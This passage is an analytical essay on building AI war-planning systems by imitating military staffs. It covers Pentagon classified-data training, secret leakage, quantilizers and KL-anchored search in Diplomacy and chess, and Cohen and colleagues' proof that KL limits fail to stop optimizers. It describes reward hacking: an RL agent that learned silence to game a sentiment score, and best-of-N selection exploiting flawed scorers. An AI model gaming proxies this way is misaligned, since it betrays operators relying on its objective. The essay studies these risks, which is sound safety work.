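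The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes the arrangement in more detail. A copy of the model would be trained in an accredited data centre, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would rarely see any of it. The department intended to start with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. The article's examples of classified data are surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. A model could learn a lot about the world from these, but they don't show what a staff decided to do.

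Public announcements since then have mostly concerned using models, not training them. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* lists the eight companies that agreed in May 2026 to deploy their AI on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two contractors announced a plan in July to run an AI cloud inside data centres accredited for secret work. This would supply the kind of computing power such training needs. At the end of August, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to its AI portal, GenAI.mil, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

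By September 2026, users of ChatGPT Mil, the military version of ChatGPT, had been assured that their data would not train models. This sensibly protects secrets, but it also rules out what might have been the largest supply of paired examples, in which an officer describes a problem and later settles on an answer. Outsiders have trouble checking what such arrangements allow. For example, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on military contracts with four AI companies, which The Intercept had to sue to obtain.

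The choice of model is also unstable. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and by September 2026 a senior official estimated that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A stand-in's density ratio is specific to one model, so after a switch like this a developer could reuse the planning records but would have to repeat the training and all the checks.

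### How secrets could leak from a trained model

Administrators can restrict who opens a document in a filing system, but they can't lock the part of a model that holds a given secret, because training spreads the document's contents across billions of numerical weights. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military* reports a warning from Aalok Mehta, a former AI policy lead at Google and OpenAI. He is less worried about leaks to the public than about leaks within the department, because a model shared by the whole department could reveal information to people who lack the clearance to know it.

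A quantilizer would make this worse because it needs so many drafts. If one draft in a thousand repeats a secret detail, a batch of a thousand has a 63% chance of containing it. Someone would have to clear every reviewer for everything in the training data, or filter the drafts before review.

The department could train a separate model for each classified compartment, but this would divide already scarce records into smaller sets. It could instead keep secrets out of the weights and let the model look up documents that the user has permission to read. An administrator could then withdraw a document at any time. Looking up facts does not by itself teach a model to decide as a staff does, although including a few past plans in the prompt might help.

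Some training methods also limit how much any single record can affect the model. Differential privacy requires that adding or removing one record change the probability of any outcome of training by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 for ε = 1. This protection works well when millions of records are similar. With a few hundred plans, it would mostly prevent the model from learning the unusual ones, whose frequency matters most for the cost bound.

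Theft of the model would be more serious than an answer that revealed a secret, and a more accurate model would be more valuable to steal. An adversary with a copy of an accurate model could describe a crisis, generate a thousand plans, and see what American planners would probably do and how often, without extracting any documents from it.

### Would fine-tuning remove the differences from experts?

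Lamparth and colleagues write that fine-tuning the models in their wargame on classified military or strategic data "will not address the observed differences" between models and people. They argue that fine-tuning makes some strategic preferences more or less likely but does not guarantee any behaviour. They did not test this by fine-tuning a model.

The reason Lamparth and colleagues give supports only a narrower claim than theirs, that no amount of fine-tuning guarantees a model will never propose an invasion. But the differences they observed are in how often options were chosen, and fine-tuning changes such frequencies. For a common option in their game, a developer could get within about 14 percentage points of the rate among experts in general just by copying the 48 teams' rate from a table. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, predicted new participants' choices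 clearly better than the general model it started from. Lamparth and colleagues themselves suggest that fine-tuning a separate model for each simulated player might make the players' backgrounds matter, though this would take a lot of computing.

Their claim is stronger if it is about a new crisis. Centaur learned from over 10 million choices and still behaved unlike people in some games when it played alone, so a developer with a few hundred military decisions should expect a less accurate imitation. Training on surveillance reports would teach a model more about Chinese ships, but it would not make the model's tendency to hold fire more like the experts'. The prediction may well be right for the training that the Pentagon has discussed, because that training does not involve decisions.

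Researchers could settle part of this with the published wargame data by fine-tuning a model on the teams that played six of the eight versions of the game. They would measure the probability the model gives to the other teams' complete choices before and after fine-tuning. If the probability rises substantially, the claim is wrong for small changes of scenario. A different game with expert players would be a much better test of whether the improvement carries over to a new crisis. With only 12 or so held-out teams, the experiment also wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about rare options.

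### When AI writes the records

Future records may not show what people would have written without AI. One US official told Vincent that staff must run a product through AI at least once before bringing it in. That official may have nothing to do with war plans, and another complained that the government's tools are still far behind what he can use at home. But if the practice spreads to planning staffs, a developer who collects their documents in 2030 will train a model partly on the output of earlier models.

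This would distort the training and hide the distortion from anyone checking. If a language model writes a certain plan k times as often as unaided staffs do, and a share a of the documents on file repeat the model's output, a tester who treats the file as human work will measure a density ratio of k/(1 − a + ak) instead of k. The table shows the result.

| True density ratio | Measured, 10% AI-written | Measured, 50% AI-written | Measured, 90% AI-written |
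|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited (no human would write it) | 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

If a is the AI-written share of the file, the measured ratio of a plan's frequency in the model to its frequency in the record can never exceed 1/a. Once half the file is AI-written, a plan that no human staff would ever produce looks at most twice as common in the model as in the record, and a tester might accept that as a good imitation.

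The assumption that documents repeat the model's output is pessimistic. If an officer uses AI only to shorten sentences and keeps every decision, the record is as good as before. Officers may also learn from a draft and change their minds for good reasons, and it isn't obvious that their new judgement is less human than the old one. The record gets worse when an officer accepts a plan he would not have thought of, because the habits that limit harm in his own plans did not shape it.

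Staffs could limit the problem by saving the AI's draft next to the final version and labelling both. They could also hold some exercises each year without AI, to give testers a clean sample. Without such measures, the cleanest records will be those from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, which become more outdated every year.

### SIOP-62

Even a model that copied military planners perfectly could produce plans like the American nuclear war plan that took effect in April 1961. This was SIOP-62, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that a full attack would have sent more than 3,200 nuclear weapons to 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries.

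Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on war plans for the Pentagon at the time, later wrote that the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected 275 million people in the Soviet Union and China to die at once, and 325 million within six months. The plan included attacking China even if it had taken no part in the war. General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, objected to this, but the plan went into force.

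Competent officers wrote SIOP-62 through the proper procedures, so a model that imitated them faithfully would write it too. It would do so often, because the United States had hardly any other plan for a general war with the Soviet Union. If SIOP-62 made up 95% of the base distribution, a quantilizer at q = 0.1 would choose it at least half the time, as with the overproduced blockade in the strait example.

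The planners had estimated most of those deaths, so they were not an unforeseen cost in the sense used here. A proxy score that penalized deaths would put the plan at the bottom of the ranking, and if milder plans made up at least a tenth of the distribution, a quantilizer at q = 0.1 would never choose it. But the planners' damage estimates relied on blast and largely ignored fire. Scientists first described in the early 1980s how smoke from burning cities could darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world, so no score written in 1961 could have included a penalty for that.

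For such hidden harm, a perfect imitation gives a valid bound that is too weak to help. Suppose one plan in a hundred would cause 300 million deaths that nobody had counted. Plans would then cause at least 3 million deaths on average, and the bound at q = 0.1 would be at least 30 million.

SIOP-62 was a standard plan that was more dangerous than a rare alternative, contrary to the usual assumption about rare plans. The planners' usual rules demanded a high probability of destroying each target, so they assigned several weapons to many targets, which made the plan deadlier. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, the White House aide Carl Kaysen outlined a much smaller attack on Soviet nuclear forces, which he estimated would kill fewer than a million people. His plan would still have been a nuclear first strike with a serious risk of retaliation, but by the planners' own measure of deaths, it was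 hundreds of times less harmful than SIOP-62.

No president ever ordered the attack. Staffs write plans knowing that someone else will decide whether to use them, and that person provides some of the system's restraint. A model trained on the staff's documents would learn what plans the staff offered but not how often presidents rejected them.

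## Has planning anchored to imitated humans worked in strategy games?

Unlike military archives, online games record every move of many thousands of people making the same kinds of decision under the same rules. The game most like war planning is Diplomacy, in which seven players fight for control of Europe. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of them with supply centres, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. Each turn, all players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, then reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, and hardly anyone wins without such help, so players constantly form and break alliances.

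A unit has about 26 legal orders on average, so a player with only three units can choose from more than 17,000 combinations. If nobody wins outright, the players share the score in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each holds. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

### The anchoring rule

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined imitation with planning. They first trained a neural network on recorded games to predict people's moves. This gives a human policy t, where t(a) is the probability that a person would choose action a in the current position. The program then estimates each action's value u(a) by looking ahead, and chooses an action with probability proportional to

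t(a) × exp(u(a)/L)

L sets the strength of the anchor. When L is very large, the exponential is close to 1 for every action, so the program simply imitates people. As L approaches zero, the program picks the highest-value action among those with nonzero probability under t.

This is the formula for ideal preference tuning, with L in place of β and the human policy in place of the pretrained model.

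In Diplomacy, an action's value depends on what the other six players do at the same time. The program therefore takes up to 30 likely actions for each player from the human policy and simulates the turn hundreds of times. In each simulation, every player uses the rule to choose an action, based on the values of its actions in the simulations so far, and a second network estimates how good the resulting position is.

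Jacob and colleagues had one copy of each version play 700 games against six copies of the pure imitation model.

| Anchor | Average score against six imitators |
|---|---|
| L = 0.1 | 21.1% |
| L = 0.01 | 44.2% |
| L = 0.001 | 52.7% |
| L = 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| None (L = 0) | 46.5% |

The version with L = 0.1 played clearly better than the imitation model and predicted people's orders just as accurately in 226 held-out human games. The version with L = 0.001 was better than unanchored search at both winning and predicting people's orders. A weak anchor probably helps because the program also uses the rule to predict its opponents.

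Results were similar in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The imitation model learned from about 236,000 two-player games, in which people averaged 15.9 points out of 25. It predicted 64% of people's moves, yet two copies playing together averaged only 8.8 points. When the copies always took the move the model rated most probable, the average rose to 19.7. A quantilizer can't do this, because it needs varied samples from the model.

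Search without an anchor raised the Hanabi score to about 20 points but predicted only 25% of human moves. Anchored search with L = 2 (Hanabi's values are on a larger scale) averaged 21.6 points and predicted 62%. Jacob and colleagues found that anchored search was especially good at avoiding mistakes that lose the whole game, because the estimated values of those moves are so low. A war planner could avoid some human blunders in the same way, provided it gives them low enough scores.

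### Diplodocus against human players

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) added self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. The program, Diplodocus, plays a version of Diplomacy without messages. Its human policy was trained only on the moves of the higher-rated half of players in about 46,000 online games.

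Diplodocus keeps the human anchor throughout self-play. To allow for differences between people, it gives simulated players different values of L, so that some stay close to typical human play and others depart from it much more freely. For its own moves it uses L = 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it uses L = 0.01 to make its openings more varied and humanlike.

The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. Four programs played 50 games each. The ranking includes only the 43 people and programs that played at least five games.

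| Program | Training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger anchor | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker anchor | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Learned to beat pure imitators | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, so these games don't show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even than BRBot, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge. Its lead over DORA is much less likely to be due to luck.

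One of three experts who reviewed anonymized Diplomacy games noticed that DORA, playing Turkey, kept playing as if Russia would not attack. The expert also thought it did not allow for players who would rather take revenge than make their best move. DORA had trained only by playing copies of itself, which gave it no reason to expect such behavior. Weak search was not the problem, since DORA's method had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of the game.

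Starting from human play was not enough either. The program DNVI began self-play with networks trained on human games but had no anchor afterwards, and it drifted away from human play. Against a mixed group of programs it averaged 15%, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. Earlier, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, had trained an imitation model called DipNet on more than 150,000 human games and then trained it further through self-play. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, the self-play version did better against other self-play programs but worse against programs that imitated people.

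All three experts picked a version of Diplodocus as the most humanlike program, but they disagreed more about quality. One called Diplodocus-Low's play exceptional, another called it very weak, and the third found it very human-like but said some of its moves were stronger than a person would make. Reviewers checking a stand-in's plans could likewise agree that the plans look human but disagree about how good they are.

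### Cicero

The full game of Diplomacy includes private negotiation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, Science, 2022) describes Cicero, which negotiates with people in ordinary English. The paper's dataset contains 125,261 online games, 40,408 of them with dialogue, and nearly 13 million messages.

A planning module, rather than the language model, chooses Cicero's moves. It first uses the board and the conversation to predict what each player will do, taking into account how strong an action is and how likely people are to play it. The module's self-play training penalized departures from human behaviour. The 2.7-billion-parameter language model writes messages to fit the planned moves, and filters discard messages that are nonsensical or strategically poor.

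Cicero played 40 games anonymously in an online league between August and October 2022. It averaged more than twice the human players' score and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. This is good evidence that human-anchored planning works in a game where success depends on other people's trust.

The messages also illustrate why a low training loss is weak evidence of a good imitation. An expert judged messages that different versions of the language model wrote in 126 situations. A version that could not see the board wrote messages consistent with the board 62% of the time, compared with 84% for a version that could see it. Yet the second version's average loss on human messages was only about 0.01 nats per token lower.

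### Maia and the limits of predicting people

Chess offers a simpler test of imitation, with far more data. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of models that predict human moves at a chosen level of skill. Each model learned from roughly 10 million games on the website Lichess between players with similar skill ratings. Jacob and colleagues measured how often the most probable move in each of three Maia models matched the move a person had played. They then added a short search anchored to the model's probabilities. For Go, they trained a similar model on about 73,000 professional games.

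| Players | Imitation alone | With the best anchored search |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |

Even a perfect imitation would not reach 100% move accuracy because, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) notes, the same player will not always make the same decision in the same position. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) similarly criticizes move accuracy for failing to capture how much human decisions naturally vary. The average loss takes more of the distribution into account, and a short search lowered that too, from 1.440 to 1.418 for the 1900 model. At the lower loss, the model typically gave the move a person played a probability of about 24%.

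The improvement from search was larger for stronger players and for games with more time to think, probably because players look further ahead in both cases. With the setting that best predicted 1900-rated players, the program also won 88% of its games against Maia alone. With a much weaker anchor it won 94%, but its prediction accuracy fell to 52.4%, below that of pure imitation.

Without search, the strongest Maia model plays hundreds of rating points below the people it imitates. A model trained to imitate experienced officers might similarly write plans that look right but are worse than theirs. A little anchored search might bring it closer to real planners in quality and style, though the chess results show that too much search would undo this.

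Later models each cover all skill levels. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate models with one that matched or beat earlier models at every level. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes Maia-2's 11 rating categories, which run from below 1100 to 2000 and above. *Chessformer* (2026) presented its successor, Maia-3. Its developers trained Maia-3 on blitz (short) games from January 2023 to July 2025 and weighted the data so that every skill level counted equally.

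They also discarded moves made under time pressure. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) compares Maia-3 with a model that also receives clock information. The new model predicted moves 1.3 percentage points better overall and 4.9 points better when players were critically short of time. The two models differ in other ways, but scrambling the clock information removed most of the 4.9-point gap. A model trained on routine staff work could likewise be worse at imitating planners in a crisis.

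Copying one person takes a lot of data. *Matilda* (2026), which uses Maia-3 to guide a search for humanlike moves by very strong players, reviews earlier attempts. Fine-tuning Maia on one player's games improved its accuracy by 4 to 5 points but required at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000, the general model was often better. A newer method needs only about 20 games from the target player, but it starts from models of other players who each supplied about 2,500 games. No military commander has planned enough campaigns to supply that much data.

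### How the rule differs from a quantilizer

Both methods start from human probabilities and favour actions with high scores, but the anchoring rule depends on how much better one action scores than another, while a quantilizer uses only their ranking. Suppose people would choose an action 0.1% of the time, and its value is 1 higher than that of every alternative. With L = 0.1, the anchoring rule multiplies the action's weight relative to the alternatives by e^10, or about 22,000. The action's weight is then 22.03, against 0.999 for all the alternatives together, so the program chooses it about 96% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can choose it at most 1% of the time (0.001/0.1), however high its score.

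The chess and Go searches use KL divergence with the two distributions swapped, which gives a different formula. With the same numbers, the formula would give that rare action a probability of about 90%, so swapping the distributions would not help much here.

If all the values lie between 0 and 1, the anchoring rule multiplies an action's probability by at most e^(1/L). Keeping that factor to 10 or less requires an L of at least 0.43. At L = 0.1, the rule could have made a rare action up to 22,000 times as probable. The Diplomacy program still predicted people as accurately at that setting as pure imitation did, because most Diplomacy moves differ little in value. A test of average accuracy would not reveal what happens when a rare action seems far better than the rest.

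Diplodocus's own moves have a much weaker anchor. At L = 0.0001, an action that people choose once in a thousand times reaches 96% if it is worth a tenth of a percentage point more of the final score than the alternatives. Diplodocus considers at most 30 likely actions, which excludes many rare ones. If those were 30 independent draws from the human policy, the action would be on the list about 3% of the time and could not be chosen more often than that. But the list comes from a network that self-play has already changed, so an action that is rare among people could appear on it more often.

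The strait example shows how much depends on the choice of L. Dividing the proxy scores by 100 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Chance of disabling the command network | Average proxy score | Average unforeseen cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 5% | 84 | 6 |
| Anchoring rule, L = 0.1 | 8% | 81 | 9 |
| Anchoring rule, L = 0.01 | 99% | 95 | 100 |

An operator can tell from q how far a quantilizer can depart from human plans. With the anchoring rule, the departure also depends on the gaps between scores. Suppose a mistake in the scorer gave the plan to disable the command network 195 points instead of 95. The quantilizer would behave as before, because the plan was already at the top. At L = 0.1, the anchoring rule would choose the plan almost always instead of 8% of the time.

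In Diplomacy, this sensitivity is usually an advantage. If a player finds a rare move that wins the game, a program should play it, but a quantilizer usually wouldn't. For a given average KL divergence from the human policy, no rule gets a higher expected value than KL regularization. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on whether a very high score is more likely to be a real opportunity or an error. It is often a real opportunity in a game with fixed rules, but in war planning, a plan that appears far better than anything a staff would normally propose deserves suspicion.

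### What carries over to war planning

The most useful lesson for military planners from DORA's failure is that a planner can badly misjudge people if it assumes they will behave as it does. War planners also have to predict how allies and adversaries will react, and a model of people could help with this even if it never wrote their own side's plans. For that purpose, predicting common reactions correctly matters more than never producing an inhuman one.

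The game results are weaker evidence that a model trained to imitate military planners could replace them as the source of plans. Maia's developers had millions of games for each level of skill, and no military archive is nearly that large. Diplomacy's rules specify every legal order and determine the result of each turn, so a program can play itself as often as computing power allows. A military simulator can also run many times, but someone has to guess how a government would respond to a blockade.

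The anchor also had a different purpose. Developers used it to make their programs play well and in ways that people could work with, and they judged its strength largely by those results. The human policy was not especially cautious. It came from people playing a game about conquest, in which nobody dies and a player who betrays an ally loses at most a few points.

None of these experiments measured unforeseen harm. The score in Diplomacy or Hanabi is the players' whole objective, so a program cannot do harm that the score leaves out. Diplodocus's high ranking shows that planning anchored to imitated humans can win games, but it doesn't show that the anchor protects against mistakes in the objective.

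Researchers could test this with the same game records. They could give a planner an incomplete score, such as the number of supply centres it will hold next year, and judge it by the final result, which also depends on whether other players still trust it. Comparing the anchoring rule, a quantilizer and an unanchored search would show how much hidden harm each did for the same gain in the incomplete score. The human policy would still be learned, and any of the planners might exploit its errors, but researchers could at least measure many of those errors using tens of thousands of recorded games.

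## What happens when an optimizer searches an imitation for high-scoring plans?

Unlike the Diplomacy programs, a war planner has an incomplete score, and its imitation of military planners will sometimes give a little probability to plans that no officer would write. If those plans score well, an optimizer will find them. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that limiting the KL divergence between a reinforcement learning (RL) policy and an imitation does not reliably prevent this, and that more training data barely helps. The argument also covers the KL penalty in preference tuning.

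### What a careful imitator cannot rule out

The imitator in their argument is Bayesian. It considers many hypotheses about how people decide, weights each one by how well it has predicted the records so far, and averages the predictions. The leading hypotheses agree in familiar situations but may disagree in a new one, and the records can't show which is right.

Suppose that officers have written thousands of plans without proposing a nuclear first strike, and that no enemy has yet destroyed one of their early-warning satellites. The officers might never propose a first strike, or they might propose one as soon as they lose a satellite. Both fit every recorded plan equally well, so no number of such plans changes how much weight the imitator gives each hypothesis. If the satellite hypothesis starts with 0.1% of the weight and the other has the rest, it still has 0.1% after ten million plans.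 When an enemy destroys a satellite, the imitator gives a first strike a probability of 0.1%, even if no officer would ever propose one.

That is sensible forecasting, but an optimizer can exploit it. An optimizer that makes the strike certain diverges from the imitator by −ln 0.001, or about 6.9 nats. It incurs this divergence only once, because the strike fits the satellite hypothesis and the imitator then predicts more decisions of the same kind.

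Cohen and colleagues use an idealized imitator, Solomonoff induction, whose hypotheses are all the computer programs that could have produced the records. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight. "Find the plan with the highest score and carry it out" is a short program even when the plan is intricate, so the imitator gives it far more weight than equally inhuman behaviour that takes a long program to describe.

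### A limit that more data does not tighten

Their main theorem is that after any event happens for the first time, some policy gets an expected score as close to the maximum as one likes while its KL divergence from the imitator stays below a fixed limit. The limit is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the score, the event and the target value, plus a constant for the search code.

The proof pairs each hypothesis with a twin that makes the same predictions until the event and pursues the score afterwards. If the twin's program is Δ bits longer, its starting weight is 2^−Δ times the original's. The records can't change that ratio, because the two have predicted them equally well. When the event occurs, the twins together hold at least about 2^−Δ of the total weight.

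Neither the amount of training data nor the demonstrators' caution appears in this bound. More data helps only because the simpler new events have already happened, so the next one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing in your second month of life. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any unbounded, increasing computable function. An optimizer can also imitate people faithfully until such an event occurs, which leaves its whole KL budget available for that moment.

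War often produces new events that take only a few words to describe, such as the first large-scale poison gas attack in 1915 and the first atomic bombing in 1945. Commanders look for moves that the enemy has never seen, because the enemy will have no plan for them. A planner's own moves can also create a situation that no staff has faced.

The length of the descriptions determines whether the limit is low enough to matter. Cohen and colleagues call the constant small, but it has to cover an extra program that performs a tree search and applies Bayes' rule. If that program took 200 bits, the optimizer would need about 139 nats. That is a lot for a single plan, but the theorem concerns the total over a system's lifetime. A system allowed 10 nats per plan would have 140 after 14 plans if it could save its unused allowance.

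Real neural networks are not Bayesian, and some have the opposite fault of being overconfident in unfamiliar situations. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to imitate experts at tasks such as opening a door with a simulated robot hand. The networks predicted a narrow range of actions in situations close to the demonstrations and an even narrower range far from them, where they should have been less certain. A KL penalty then pulls the planner strongly towards these predictions, even if they are poor. This would be no safer for war planning, since the network may confidently predict a plan that no officer would write.

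### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument with the pretrained version of the language model Mixtral. They set up a written conversation between a teacher and a student. An agent trained by reinforcement learning chose the teacher's words, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate program rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for departing from what Mixtral would have written as the teacher.

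With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Silent turns use few tokens, so the agent could collect many of these rewards before the conversation ended. It used most of its budget in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more turns. With 10 nats, it used nearly its whole budget on the same change and only partly succeeded.

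GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Which was better? | Which was more complex or unpredictable? |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent v. pretrained Mixtral | 11% v. 89% | 4% v. 96% |
| 10-nat agent v. pretrained Mixtral | 15% v. 85% | 29% v. 71% |
| 20-nat agent v. 10-nat agent | 18% v. 82% | 14% v. 86% |

Doubling the length of the conversation left the share of empty replies about the same with a budget of 10 nats and raised it with 20, even though the budget per token halved. The smaller budget per token therefore didn't bring the agent closer to Mixtral in this respect. Developers who watch the average KL per token could miss a permanent change in behaviour like this one, because the agent used the KL needed for it at the start.

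With a budget of 10 nats, an optimizer can always do something that Mixtral would do only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher stays silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one of 22,000 real conversations. They infer that the agent was further from real teachers than from Mixtral, but they had no real conversations to check this against. Mixtral may also have learned from broken transcripts on the internet and predicted those correctly.

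They say that both the model and the training were too weak to show the failure the theorem describes. Silence is a simple policy, but its simplicity doesn't come from maximizing the score, so the experiment doesn't test whether high-scoring policies tend to be simple. They also trained only three agents with a KL budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had gained much less reward. The experiment does show that an optimizer can push a language model into a simple pattern with only a small KL divergence from the original model.

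A reader on the discussion page *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggests requiring a text to look normal in summary as well as token by token. The summary "The teacher says nothing for twenty turns" would look strange even if each token looked normal on its own. Officers could apply the same check to a one-page summary of a campaign plan, although nobody seems to have tested whether this helps.

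### Does the argument reach a quantilizer?

The theorem does not settle the question for quantilizers, because a quantilizer limits the density ratio and not the KL divergence. But its proof shows that the imitator gives any course of action at least about 2^−Δ times the probability that the optimizing policy gives it. This sets a lower bound on e, the share of plans that no human would write, and ordinary records can't reduce that bound.

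The consequences are much milder for a quantilizer. In the satellite example, the imitator gives a first strike a probability of 0.1%. Suppose the strike gets the highest score. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, from the imitator. The table compares this quantilizer with planners that are allowed to depart equally far from the imitator by other measures.

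| What the planner must keep at or below 10 | Highest possible chance of a first strike |
|---|---|
| e to the power of the KL divergence | 43% |
| The average density ratio | 9.6% |
| The largest density ratio (quantilizer) | 1% |

These limits are all Rényi divergences, a family that runs from KL divergence to the largest density ratio. Measures outside the family can be worse than KL. One is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a planner only has to stay within a given total variation distance of the imitator, all the probability it adds goes to the highest-scoring actions. A limit of 0.1 would therefore let it order the strike about 10% of the time, even if the imitation were perfect and no human would ever order one.

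Strong selection removes the quantilizer's advantage. At q = 0.001, it could order the first strike every time. But if the inhuman behaviour takes 200 extra bits to describe, its share of the imitation's plans is so small that a single draw would be very unlikely to produce it at any realistic value of q.

Repeated selection can change what the imitator predicts. Suppose that officers choose the toughest option, which also scores highest, at one decision in ten, and that the imitator gives 0.1% of its weight to the hypothesis that they always choose it in this new kind of crisis. A planner that quantilizes each move at q = 0.1 will choose the toughest option on the first move, then add that choice to the history from which the imitator predicts the next one. After three tough moves, the "always tough" hypothesis has 50% of the weight, and after four it has 91%. If the operator then switched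 to pure imitation, the planner would still have a 92% chance of choosing the toughest option on the next move.

The imitator has treated the AI planner's choices as evidence about people. A language model that continues its own text can make the same mistake, as Mixtral did when it predicted more silence. Developers could label the AI planner's moves in the record and train the imitator not to learn from them. Sampling whole campaign plans from the imitator and choosing among them only once also avoids the problem, as long as events follow the plan.

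### Why more drafts can give worse plans

Several recent studies examine what happens as selection gets stronger in best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N drafts. The strait example already shows their common finding. If one point of unforeseen cost cancels one point of score, the results are as follows.

| q | Average proxy score | Score minus unforeseen cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 62 |
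| 0.3 | 83 | 79 |
| 0.1 | 89 | 78 |
| 0.05 | 89 | 68 |
| 0.01 | 95 | −6 |

The true value can rise, peak and then collapse while the proxy score never falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. The paper proves that under common conditions the true value has at most one turning point as selection strengthens. It calls this the inevitability of reward hacking, but the theorem also allows the true value to keep improving.

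One experiment used 60,000 answers to a single prompt from a small language model, and a proxy deliberately made wrong only for answers near the top of its ranking. Even when the proxy was wrong for just the top 5%, choosing less greedily gave a true reward 10% higher than best-of-N (taking the answer the proxy ranks highest), starting at about 50 answers. The method for finding the best strength of selection needs some answers with known true scores, which a military planner would not have.

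*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* gives an upper limit on the loss that has two main parts. The first shrinks as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows as ε√N, where ε is the typical size of the scorer's errors on the language model's answers. If scores run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, the second part reaches 1 at N = 100, leaving out constants, so the limit no longer guarantees anything. The paper also proves that losses of about this size occur in some cases. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with N and then fell, while the scorer's ratings kept rising.

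The paper's alternative gives zero weight to answers that score below a cutoff and weights the rest in proportion to how far they exceed it. A setting β controls how strongly it selects. With scores from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, no answer can become more than 11 times as probable as under the language model, so the method resembles a quantilizer that also accounts for the size of the scores. Drawing more samples can't push its performance below a guaranteed level. But the guarantee depends on a small average scoring error, and the error on a rare, catastrophic plan hardly affects that average.

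*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) evaluates methods by win rate, which is how often a judge would prefer one method's answer to another's. By this measure too, best-of-N can exploit a flawed scorer, and the paper proposes a variant that provably does not. But win rate is a poor measure for war planning because it ignores how much better or worse each plan is. A planner whose plans are slightly better 99 times out of 100 and start a nuclear war the other time has a win rate of 99%.

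### Selecting before imitating

All these methods search the output of a trained imitation, which includes the imitation's errors. Carey instead ranked the human runs by proxy score first, kept the top fraction, and trained a clone on only those runs. The clone still made mistakes, but no optimizer then selected the mistakes that scored well.

The proxy scores were easy to exploit. In the task with a car between two hills, the proxy was distance to the right, and the optimizer parked the car on the right-hand hill without reaching the finish. The proxy for the hopping robot rewarded leaning forward, so the optimizer made the robot lean until it fell. In pinball, the optimizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce forever. Quantilizing clearly beat plain imitation only for the hopping robot. The people who made the robot lean furthest forward also tended to make it hop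 well, so the runs with the highest proxy scores were better examples to copy.

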